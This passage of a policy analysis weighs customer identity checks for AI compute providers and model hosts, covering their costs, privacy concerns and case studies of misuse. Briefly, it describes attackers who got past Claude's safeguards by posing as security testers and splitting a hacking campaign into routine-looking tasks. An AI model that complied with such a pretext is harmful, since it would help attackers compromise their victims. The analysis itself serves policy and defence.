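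Anthropic did not disclose what identity information it held about the account holders. The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms that were testing defenses, and Claude accepted this. They also divided the attack into small tasks that looked routine on their own.

The check that worked took place while the accounts were in use. The activity went on long enough to trigger detection, and Anthropic banned accounts over the next ten days as it identified them.

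Verification at sign-up would more likely have delayed GTG-1002 than prevented its campaign. A program like OpenAI's Daybreak, which verifies security professionals before relaxing its restrictions, would have given someone a chance to test the operators' story, and an ordinary criminal might have failed that test. But a state-backed group could probably have used a front company or a real employee's documents, and Ansari rates account identity as inadequate against users with that level of resources. Verification might have been more useful after detection, if ownership records had let Anthropic link the accounts sooner.

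A cumulative trigger might have missed the group too. Anthropic reports peaks of multiple operations per second but gives no token counts. Suppose the group had sent five requests a second all day, each using 2,000 tokens, to a model with 50 billion active parameters. It would have used 864 million tokens, spread across more than one account, which is just under the 1 billion needed to reach the host threshold. Longer requests could have put the total well over the threshold.

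### Stolen keys and false accounts

Storm-2139 is Microsoft's name for a network that sold access to the Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft's customers use OpenAI's models. Microsoft alleges that the network made thousands of harmful images, including nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities.

Microsoft already checked its customers, who had to meet eligibility criteria and give accurate names, locations and contact details, according to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025). The network got around these checks by stealing API keys from companies with access. An API key is a string of 52 random characters that a program sends with each request, and the service treats anyone with a valid key as the customer. People sometimes leave keys in code they publish, and thieves use software to search for them. Microsoft does not know how the network obtained every key.

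Better verification at sign-up would have given Microsoft more information about the customers whose keys were stolen. When Microsoft discovered the abuse in late July 2024, its customer records led to the keys' owners, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. A host can use such records to warn a customer and replace the key, but not to identify the thief.

Microsoft found the people behind the network by other means. It sued ten unnamed defendants in December 2024 and obtained a court order to seize a website the network relied on. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), members then speculated online about one another's identities, and suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame others. By late February 2025, Microsoft had named four people, who appeared to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

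Tighter control of credentials would have been more likely to prevent the abuse. Microsoft advises customers to replace API keys with a sign-in system that grants access by role, or at least to change their keys regularly. A verification law could require hosts to have such controls for heavy users or sensitive models. Otherwise, a thief can use a verified account without passing any check.

Key theft has continued. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an activist hacker who attacked European political organizations for a month using only stolen keys. In another case, criminals used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organizations. Anthropic observes that stolen keys help attackers hide, because the activity appears to come from the key's owner.

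Criminals can also defeat the identity check itself. One group had software that got through automated identity verification on exchanges and marketplaces. The group also built fake verification pages that sent a victim's real documents to the genuine service. The victim completed the check, and the group took over the verified session.

Anthropic also accuses several Chinese AI companies of using false accounts to collect Claude's answers as training data. It says Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 860 each. If an exchange used 10,000 tokens, each account would use 8.6 million tokens a day, less than 1 percent of the host threshold in the example, but together the accounts would use about 30 times the threshold. Anthropic competes with Alibaba and is itself the source of the claim that Alibaba was responsible, but this calculation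 doesn't depend on who ran the accounts.

Anthropic can require identification when it sees signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail the check. This makes each false account more expensive to keep. But when Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool.

### Restricted organizations renting advanced chips

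Verification is more effective when a rule depends on who the customer is. A hacker's identity records can contain nothing suspicious, but a company barred from using certain chips has to hide its identity to get them.

VOA's *Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud, rivals to access US chips, AI*, a Reuters report from August 2024, describes a review of more than 50 Chinese tender documents, which showed that at least 11 Chinese organizations had sought restricted US technology or cloud services. Four named Amazon Web Services and obtained access through Chinese intermediaries. Shenzhen University, for example, paid Yunda Technology 200,000 yuan, about $28,000, for an Amazon account with access to Nvidia A100 and H100 chips.

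These rentals broke no US rule at the time. Amazon told Reuters that it complied with US trade law but did not say what it knew about the organizations behind the intermediaries. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, which argues for mandatory verification in *Issues in Science and Technology*, points out that the Shenzhen case became public only because journalists read the procurement documents.

Commerce's 2024 proposal would have required Amazon to identify Yunda and make sure foreign resellers checked their own customers. An investigator could then have learned about the university from customer records. But the university could still have rented the chips, because the proposal did not automatically ban such rentals.

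Larger arrangements came later. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that the Shanghai startup INF Tech used chips at a site in Jakarta. The Manila Times' *China's ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips* (2026) describes another Journal report, about plans by ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, to use 36,000 chips in Malaysia. The table below compares some of these cases with the November 2026 threshold.

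| Customer | Chips | Approximate TPP | More than 12 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen University | About 19 H100s for a month, at $2 per chip-hour | 300,000 | No |
| Institute of the University of Science and Technology of China | 4,000 A100s sought | 20 million | Yes |
| INF Tech | 2,300 Blackwell chips | 83 million | Yes |
| ByteDance | 36,000 B200s planned | 1.3 billion | Yes |

Shenzhen University probably rented fewer than 19 chips, because cloud companies charged more than $2 an hour per chip in 2024. Its rental would be far too small to fall under the new rule, which also would not apply if Amazon's chips were in the United States. Reuters could not identify the cloud company that provided the 4,000 A100s, so those chips might already have been in China, where the rule on remote access would be of little use.

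Indosat, the Indonesian telecommunications company that rented servers to INF Tech, already knew who would use the chips, so it did not need a better identity check. According to PC Gamer, it paid about $100 million for the servers and, by the Journal's account, did so after securing its customer in Shanghai. But no rule at the time made the customer's identity a reason to refuse. The new rule does, and because the arrangement involved nearly seven times the threshold amount, it would now need a license, which BIS could deny.

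Verification would therefore have changed the outcome for INF Tech only if combined with a restriction. It can stop a rental when it shows that the customer is someone the provider has reason to refuse. For small rentals like Shenzhen University's, it would still mainly help with attribution.

The INF Tech case also involved a server supplier, which customer checks would not cover. Indosat bought its servers from Aivres, a US manufacturer whose parent company is one-third owned by Inspur, a Chinese firm on a US trade blacklist. A data center could verify every customer without learning about Aivres's link to Inspur.

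### Models on hardware the user owns

A compute provider cannot verify someone who runs a model at home. Whether running a model at home is practical depends first on memory. The following table gives the minimum number of chips needed to run each of several open-weight models, using either H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each or gaming cards with 24.

| Model | Year | Memory for parameters | H100s | Gaming cards |
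|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 2025 | 8 GB | 1 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2025 | 13 GB | 1 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2025 | About 61 GB | 1 | 3 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 2025 | About 671 GB | 9 | 28 |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 1.4 TB | 18 | 59 |

The figures for the two gpt-oss models come from OpenAI's model card. The DeepSeek figure is based on one byte for each of the model's 671 billion parameters, which is how the company published them. These are minimums, as in the fine-tuning examples, though users can compress the parameters further.

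An extended duty would miss models that people run or fine-tune on their own gaming cards, because no compute provider is involved. In 2025, one card could run a useful small model, and three could hold the model on which OpenAI tested worst-case fine-tuning. Light fine-tuning of a compressed 70-billion-parameter model, at about 40 gigabytes, would fit on two.

The most capable models are harder to run at home, but someone with enough money and time could do it. In 2025, Apple began selling a desktop computer with up to 512 gigabytes of memory available to its graphics processor. Three with that much memory could hold Kimi K3. At an assumed 20 tokens a second, they would take 29 days to produce 50 million tokens, the budget for one of AISI's hacking runs. The real time would be shorter because much of an agent's budget goes to reading text, which is faster than writing it. An attacker with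 one valuable target might accept the wait, but one with hundreds of targets would need many more machines.

### Companies with their own data centers, and providers abroad

Much larger operations also involve no customer relationship when the developer owns the chips. If the laboratory in the first table bought its 20,000 chips and housed them in its own building, every "Yes" in its row would become "No". Google and Meta train models in data centers they own. A law can require such companies to report large training runs or deployments, but that duty would fall on developers or chip owners, because a compute provider would have no customer to verify.

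An inference host that owns its chips would still have customers, so a direct duty on hosts would apply to it as before.

US rules only partly cover foreign providers. A criminal in Europe who rents 1,000 H100s from a European provider falls outside the November 2026 rule, and so does a Chinese company that rents 700. A national identification rule like Commerce's 2024 proposal would cover US providers and their foreign resellers but leave independent foreign providers to their own governments' rules.

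Other governments may ask for different information. According to The Vanguard USA (2026), Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centers there would have to disclose GPU imports and power use. This could show regulators how much capacity exists and where, but they would still need customer records to find out who was using it.

Customers can also move to a provider with weaker controls. In the September 2026 report, Anthropic says that staff at the Chinese company Zhipu gave up trying to collect hacking answers from Claude Fable and switched to an older Claude model and another US company's model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. These safeguards applied to model output, but strict identity checks at one host would give customers a similar reason to switch. Requiring the same checks of all domestic hosts would remove the easiest alternatives, though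 foreign hosts would remain.

### Do open weights make these controls obsolete?

Ansari cites Alexander's argument that highly capable open-weight models make control through compute "partly obsolete", because running them no longer depends on a few cloud companies. Defenders of compute controls can reply that the number of running copies still matters, because every additional group of working agents needs more chips, even though the parameters are free to download.

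The reply is correct about buying chips but less convincing about renting them. The next table compares the two, assuming an H100 costs $25,000 to buy and $2 an hour to rent.

| Use | H100s | Cost to buy | Rent for 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy of Kimi K3 | 18 | $450,000 | $26,000 |
| 1,000 agents using a model with 50 billion active parameters | 50 | $1.25 million | $72,000 |
| 15,000 agents using the same model | 758 | $19 million | $1.1 million |
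| The laboratory's pretraining run | 20,000 | $500 million | $29 million |

Buying the chips costs about as much as renting them for 17 months, before servers, electricity and staff. A group planning a short campaign therefore has a strong reason to rent. A company that expects to use the chips for several years may prefer to buy, and a fairly small company could afford enough to run 1,000 agents.

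Organizations that cannot legally buy the chips have the strongest need for rented capacity. ByteDance could afford to build its own data centers, yet it planned to use another company's chips in Malaysia. Zhejiang Lab, a Chinese research institute, wrote in a 2024 tender that it wanted Amazon's services because Alibaba could not supply enough computing power for the institute's model, VOA reported. It later said it had not made the purchase. Controls on large rentals still matter for customers like these, even if every model they want is free to download.

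Open weights weaken the controls much more for attacks that need only moderate scale. GTG-1002 used Claude in September 2025. AISI estimates that the open-weight GLM-5.2 got as far in simulated network attacks as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released two months after detecting the group. A group attempting a similar campaign in late 2026 could therefore download a model at least roughly as good at hacking as the one GTG-1002 used, and Anthropic would be unable to detect the activity.

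Such a group might rent 24 H100s, enough to hold Kimi K3 with some memory to spare. Renting them for ten days would cost about $11,500. The rental would provide 3 percent of the capacity needed to trigger a check and use 8 percent of the monthly cumulative threshold. An account trigger would record whatever identity the group supplied. A model trigger would apply only if the group disclosed which model it was running.

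Customers could avoid even these checks by buying the chips themselves. Governments could extend the duty to sellers making large domestic sales of AI chips, as export rules already require sellers to check some foreign buyers. A record of who bought 758 H100s would cover part of what compute providers cannot see. Checks on large sales would do little about gaming cards, which people buy in shops for other reasons, or chips that owners have already installed.

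## What an extended duty would cost

An account trigger covers the small fine-tuning jobs and short hacking runs that compute thresholds miss, but it requires checking every customer. Providers pay for staff and software to make the checks, keep records current and deal with false alarms. Customers have to submit documents and wait, and some lose access because they cannot prove who they are. If only one country imposes the duty, its providers may lose business to competitors abroad.

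### The official estimate

In its proposed rule, the Commerce Department (2024) assumed that an operations manager would need 20 minutes to collect and verify a new customer's information. It valued the manager's time at $118 an hour, double the average wage to allow for benefits and overhead, so each check would cost $39. It expected each provider to open between 100 and 1,000 accounts a year that would need a check.

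The Department was much less sure how many companies the rule would cover. Its low estimate was 25 core providers, 20 of which would have to set up a new program. Its high estimate also included all 1,812 telecommunications resellers in the United States, although the Department thought most of them did not resell computing.

| Yearly cost to all US providers | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
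| Checking new accounts | $77,880 | $71.5 million |
| Updating the written program | $97,440 | $72.8 million |
| Annual certifications | $34,580 | $6.6 million |
| Processing reports on foreign resellers and customers | $25,525 | $15.2 million |
| Set-up costs, spread over ten years | $41,208 | $5.6 million |
| Total | $276,633 | $171.7 million |

The high total is about 620 times the low one, mostly because it covers more companies. Its company count is almost certainly too high, but 1,000 new accounts a year is too few for a large cloud company, so the two errors partly cancel out. In both columns, updating the written program costs more than checking customers, and a company has to update the program however few customers it has.

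The estimate leaves out customers' time and any business that providers lose. It also gives no dollar value for the benefits, because the Department lacked the data to calculate one. The proposal puts the government's own costs at $409,200, but its stated assumptions (500 notifications, each taking two officials ten hours at $102.30 an hour) come to $1.02 million.

These prices do not apply to the November 2026 rule, which requires harder ownership checks and creates work for chip exporters as well as data centers. BIS calls for "robust due diligence" in its summary of the rule but does not estimate the cost there. Companies could supply cost figures in their comments.

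### What the industry said the estimate missed

*Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), from i2Coalition, a trade group of mostly small and medium-sized internet companies, compares the $39 with what banks spend. It cites a 2022 Fenergo survey of global banks, in which a single customer review cost between $500 and $4,500 and took 31 to 210 days. Nearly all the banks had 500 to 3,000 full-time staff on customer checks, and most did 2,000 to 4,000 reviews a month. Even 500 people doing 4,000 reviews a month would spend about 20 hours on each, 60 times what the Department assumed.

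The bank figures probably overstate the cost of checking most cloud customers. Fenergo sells software for these reviews, so it benefits if banks think their current methods are slow and expensive. A review that takes months is also more likely to involve a company with complicated ownership than a person opening an ordinary account. The bank range is still more realistic than $39 for a customer renting 1,000 chips through a chain of subsidiaries. But even $39 may be too high an estimate for a programmer with a passport if software does most of the checking.

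The i2Coalition also reported one member's estimate that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to set up a program. The Department had estimated 80 hours, or $9,440, for developing one. The i2Coalition says the Department ignored the engineering needed to change the sign-up process, and that secure storage for the documents would cost extra. But the member is unnamed and the calculation is unpublished, so the estimate is only a rough indication.

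Another objection is that the proposal would affect US customers, whom it was meant to exempt. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, points out that a foreign customer could escape the duty by claiming to be American. Providers would therefore have to ask Americans for proof too. CCIA (2024), a trade group, argued that the Department had no authority to require this. Any duty limited to foreign customers faces this objection, and it is hard to answer. A duty that covered everyone would avoid the pretense of exempting Americans, but it would need a different legal basis and would openly cost more.

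The i2Coalition's concern about scope matters less for AI. The group feared that the proposal's broad definition of IaaS would cover blogging platforms and virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt a user's internet traffic. There are nearly 200 million live websites, so this definition could have greatly increased the number of checks. A duty limited to AI chip rentals and inference hosts would exclude almost all of these services.

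### A provider with 100,000 accounts

The following example shows how the choice of trigger affects the cost. All its figures are illustrative:

- The provider has 100,000 accounts. Of these, 1,000 rent more than 8 chips, including 10 that rent more than 1,000.
- Each year 20,000 accounts open and 20,000 close.
- A basic identity check costs $39, as in the Department's estimate, and takes place once, when the account opens.
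- A full review costs $2,500, the midpoint of the bank range, and takes place every year.

| Trigger | Checks per year | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training run of 10^26 FLOP | 10 full reviews | $25,000 |
| Capacity above 1,000 chips | 10 full reviews | $25,000 |
| Capacity above 8 chips | 1,000 full reviews | $2.5 million |
| Account | 20,000 basic checks | $780,000 |
| Account, plus capacity above 1,000 chips | 20,000 basic checks and 10 full reviews | $805,000 |

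Under the training trigger, the provider can use customers' bills to rule out nearly all of them, since a customer with 1,000 H100s would need almost eight years to reach 10^26 FLOP. The provider would still have to ask its ten largest customers whether they were training a model, but 20 hours of staff time on each would add less than $24,000 to its costs.

Extending the duty from training to all workloads therefore adds no cost for this provider if the threshold stays at 1,000 chips, because the provider reviews the same ten customers either way. Lowering the threshold raises the cost. A full review of every customer with more than 8 chips costs three times as much as a basic check of every new account, and it misses the team that fine-tunes a model on exactly 8 chips.

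The estimate depends most on the assumed price of each check. The next table shows the estimate at different prices, including an assumed $2 for a fully automated check of one person's ID.

| Trigger | Checks per year | At $2 | At $39 | At $500 | At $4,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, or capacity above 1,000 chips | 10 | $20 | $390 | $5,000 | $45,000 |
| Capacity above 8 chips | 1,000 | $2,000 | $39,000 | $500,000 | $4.5 million |
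| Account | 20,000 | $40,000 | $780,000 | $10 million | $90 million |

Using the top of the bank range instead of the Department's price multiplies the cost of an account trigger by 115, while doubling the number of new accounts only doubles it. A legislator who wants to cover every account therefore has to keep the basic check simple. Providers need to know who the beneficial owners of corporate customers are in order to add up split accounts, but requiring this information from all corporate customers would raise the average price. If companies made up a tenth of new accounts and each cost $500 to check, the yearly total would rise from $780,000 to $1.7 million.

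Continuing review would add $195,000 a year if 5 percent of the provider's accounts changed owners or addresses annually and each update cost $39. If the law also required checks on all existing accounts, those would add a one-time cost of $3.9 million.

These costs are small compared with what large customers pay. At $2 per chip-hour, a customer with 1,000 chips spends $17.5 million a year, and one with 8 chips spends $140,000. A full review would cost less than 2 percent of the smaller amount. But someone who rents one chip for four hours pays $8, and the $39 check costs almost five times that. Providers would have to charge such customers a fee, spread the cost over other customers, or stop offering very small rentals.

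### What banks show about yield

The US financial system has required customer checks for decades, but the rulemaking record shows only what banks spend on them and has no figures for how much crime they prevent. The i2Coalition also argued that nobody in the rulemaking had shown that the bank rules were a useful comparison.

The President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee concluded in a 2023 report, cited by both the i2Coalition and ITIF, that customer verification would probably not reduce abuse by foreign hackers. The committee consists of industry executives, and it was judging a plan to collect national identification information, which the Department later dropped. Its reasoning still applies to the later version because attackers can use stolen identities or take over a legitimate customer's account. The committee also said nobody had briefed it on rigorous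 studies of the tradeoffs, so its conclusion is an informed opinion.

Without a measured yield, the best a regulator can do is work out what yield would justify the cost:

- Cost per malicious customer stopped = price of a check ÷ (share of customers who are malicious × share of those whom the check stops)

If 1 in 10,000 new customers intends serious harm and a $39 check stops half of them, the example provider would stop one such customer a year at a cost of $780,000. If the check wrongly rejected 1 percent of legitimate applicants, it would turn away about 200 people a year. Spending two hours of staff time to sort out each case would add about $47,000. Whether the check is worth the cost depends on how much damage the one customer would have done and whether that person went to another provider instead.

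The formula leaves out the value of records to investigators, which can be the main benefit when a check fails to stop anyone. ITIF doubts this value too, because banks can see their customers' transactions, while cloud companies generally cannot see what their customers are running. A bank can report a suspicious pattern, such as a florist receiving 40 cash deposits just under $10,000, but a cloud company can report only that the florist has rented 40 chips. This difference weakens the case for requiring cloud companies to file suspicious activity reports, as banks do, much more than the case for requiring them to identify customers, since a name can help an investigator who already has other evidence.

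ITIF identifies two further differences. Banks have legal protection when they report suspicions, which the 2024 proposal did not give cloud companies. Banks also report to an agency with the staff and expertise to use the information, but it was unclear who in government would receive and use reports from cloud companies.

### Delay and lost business

For large rentals, waiting can cost far more than the review itself. If 1,000 chips sat idle during a bank-style review of 31 days, the provider would lose about $1.5 million in rent, and over 210 days it would lose $10 million. In practice, the provider could rent the chips to someone else, and staff could carry out the review during the weeks of negotiation that orders of this size usually involve. A customer who needs 50 chips tomorrow has no such negotiation period, so the review would delay the rental.

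ITIF expects delays for small customers as well. Few countries have electronic IDs that providers can check automatically, so staff would have to examine passports and company registrations in many languages. A regulator could reduce these delays by letting customers start with a small compute allowance while the provider completes its checks.

Customers may also leave. ITIF and the i2Coalition both predicted that law-abiding foreign customers would choose providers outside the United States. If one of the example provider's ten largest customers left, the lost revenue would be 700 times the cost of reviewing all ten. Neither group estimated how many customers would leave, and both represent or sympathize with companies that would rather avoid the duty.

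Such customers had few alternatives in 2024. According to Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, Amazon, Microsoft and Google together held about two-thirds of the world market for rented infrastructure. They warned that over time European governments could use the rules to justify favoring local companies. French AI experts had already warned President Macron that US reporting rules threatened privacy and trade secrets. ITIF feared that France would treat the identification duty as it had treated the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law that helps investigators obtain data stored abroad.

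The 2026 rule partly answers the competition objection because it also covers US-controlled chips in foreign data centers. A Chinese company looking for 1,000 advanced chips cannot avoid the rule's ownership check by moving from an American provider's site in Malaysia to a Malaysian competitor's. The objection remains strong for an account trigger that applies only to US providers, because a customer using 8 chips could switch to a European provider in an afternoon.

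Allison and Triolo suggest an international arrangement in which AI developers report to their own governments, which then share selected information. Cloud companies would only confirm that a customer had made its report. This would reduce foreign customers' fear of giving trade secrets to the US government. The arrangement would work better for a handful of frontier developers than for thousands of inference customers, who would each need a government office willing to register them.

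### Privacy

ITIF raised privacy objections. Customers would have to send sensitive documents in insecure forms, such as scans of their passports, and hackers might attack providers to get them. ITIF also said that the duty to report to the US government could conflict with foreign privacy laws, and doubted that such reporting fell under any exception in the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, which limits when US companies may disclose customer records.

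Civil-society groups raised related concerns. Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* warned that governments would order providers to hand over the stored data. Consumer Choice Center's *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024) argued that the duty would threaten online free speech. The i2Coalition pointed to people under repressive governments, who may have good reasons to stay anonymous. A leak could harm them far more than identity theft would.

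Identifying an account still reveals much less than monitoring its requests, and a provider can do it without reading any of them. An identity file holds a few facts that the customer supplies at sign-up and seldom changes. Requests can show what a lawyer is advising, what illness someone fears, or which product a company plans to launch, and they often include information about people who never agreed to share it. The average account at the inference host in the earlier example processes 4.3 million tokens a day, so two years of that account's logs would hold about 3 billion tokens.

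Verifying a customer's name makes any usage logs that exist more revealing. A law could limit this by requiring providers to keep identity files separate from usage records, and by barring anyone from combining them without a court order or evidence of a specific threat.

Retention limits would reduce the damage from a breach. With the 2024 proposal's two-year retention period, the example provider would have files on 140,000 customers at any time, 100,000 current and 40,000 former. Under the proposal, though, providers would have had to keep only a description of any document they relied on, which answers part of ITIF's objection. If the provider deleted scans after 30 days and kept the description, it would hold about 1,600 sets of scans at once. But an investigator could then no longer examine a suspicious passport that the provider had accepted six months earlier.

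The provider could also have an outside company check the documents and send back only the result, much as Anthropic does with Persona. Customers of several providers could then prove their identity once, which would save them time and might lower the price of each check. But the outside company would be a more attractive target for hackers because it would hold documents from many providers' customers. A law that encouraged this arrangement would need to set security and deletion rules for the verification company too.

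### Small providers, universities and people without documents

Fixed costs per new account are highest for small providers. A company with 1,000 accounts that opens 200 a year would spend $7,800 a year on checks at $39 each. If setting up the program costs $1 million, as the i2Coalition's member estimated, spreading this over ten years adds $100,000 a year, or $500 per new account. The provider with 100,000 accounts would pay only $5 per new account for the same system.

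In its small-business analysis, the Commerce Department (2024) rejected an exemption for small companies because attackers could move to them. This reasoning is sound, since attackers would look for a provider with no checks. The proposal let a provider adopt another's identification program and offered exemptions to companies with approved programs for deterring abuse. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST submits comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's proposed regulation* describes work on a consortium approach to such programs. If small companies could share one verification service, they would avoid most of the set-up cost and still check their customers.

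The burden on academics would depend largely on who the customer is. A university that rents chips for its researchers could go through one check and manage access itself, but a student who rents a few chips for a thesis would need an individual check. Many universities have no owners, so a rule would have to specify which officers count as controlling them. Under the 2024 proposal, a foreign student in the United States would have counted as a US person, while a co-author abroad with a separate account would have needed verification.

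Some people have no document that a provider will accept, or have one that its software cannot read. The i2Coalition warned that providers might have to refuse them. The 2024 proposal allowed methods other than documents, so a provider could accept confirmation from a bank, employer or university. It could also offer unverified customers a small allowance of computing time. Even 8 chips for a day are enough to remove a model's safeguards, but an allowance limited to a few chip-hours, or to hosted models that keep their safeguards, would let these customers do some work with less risk.
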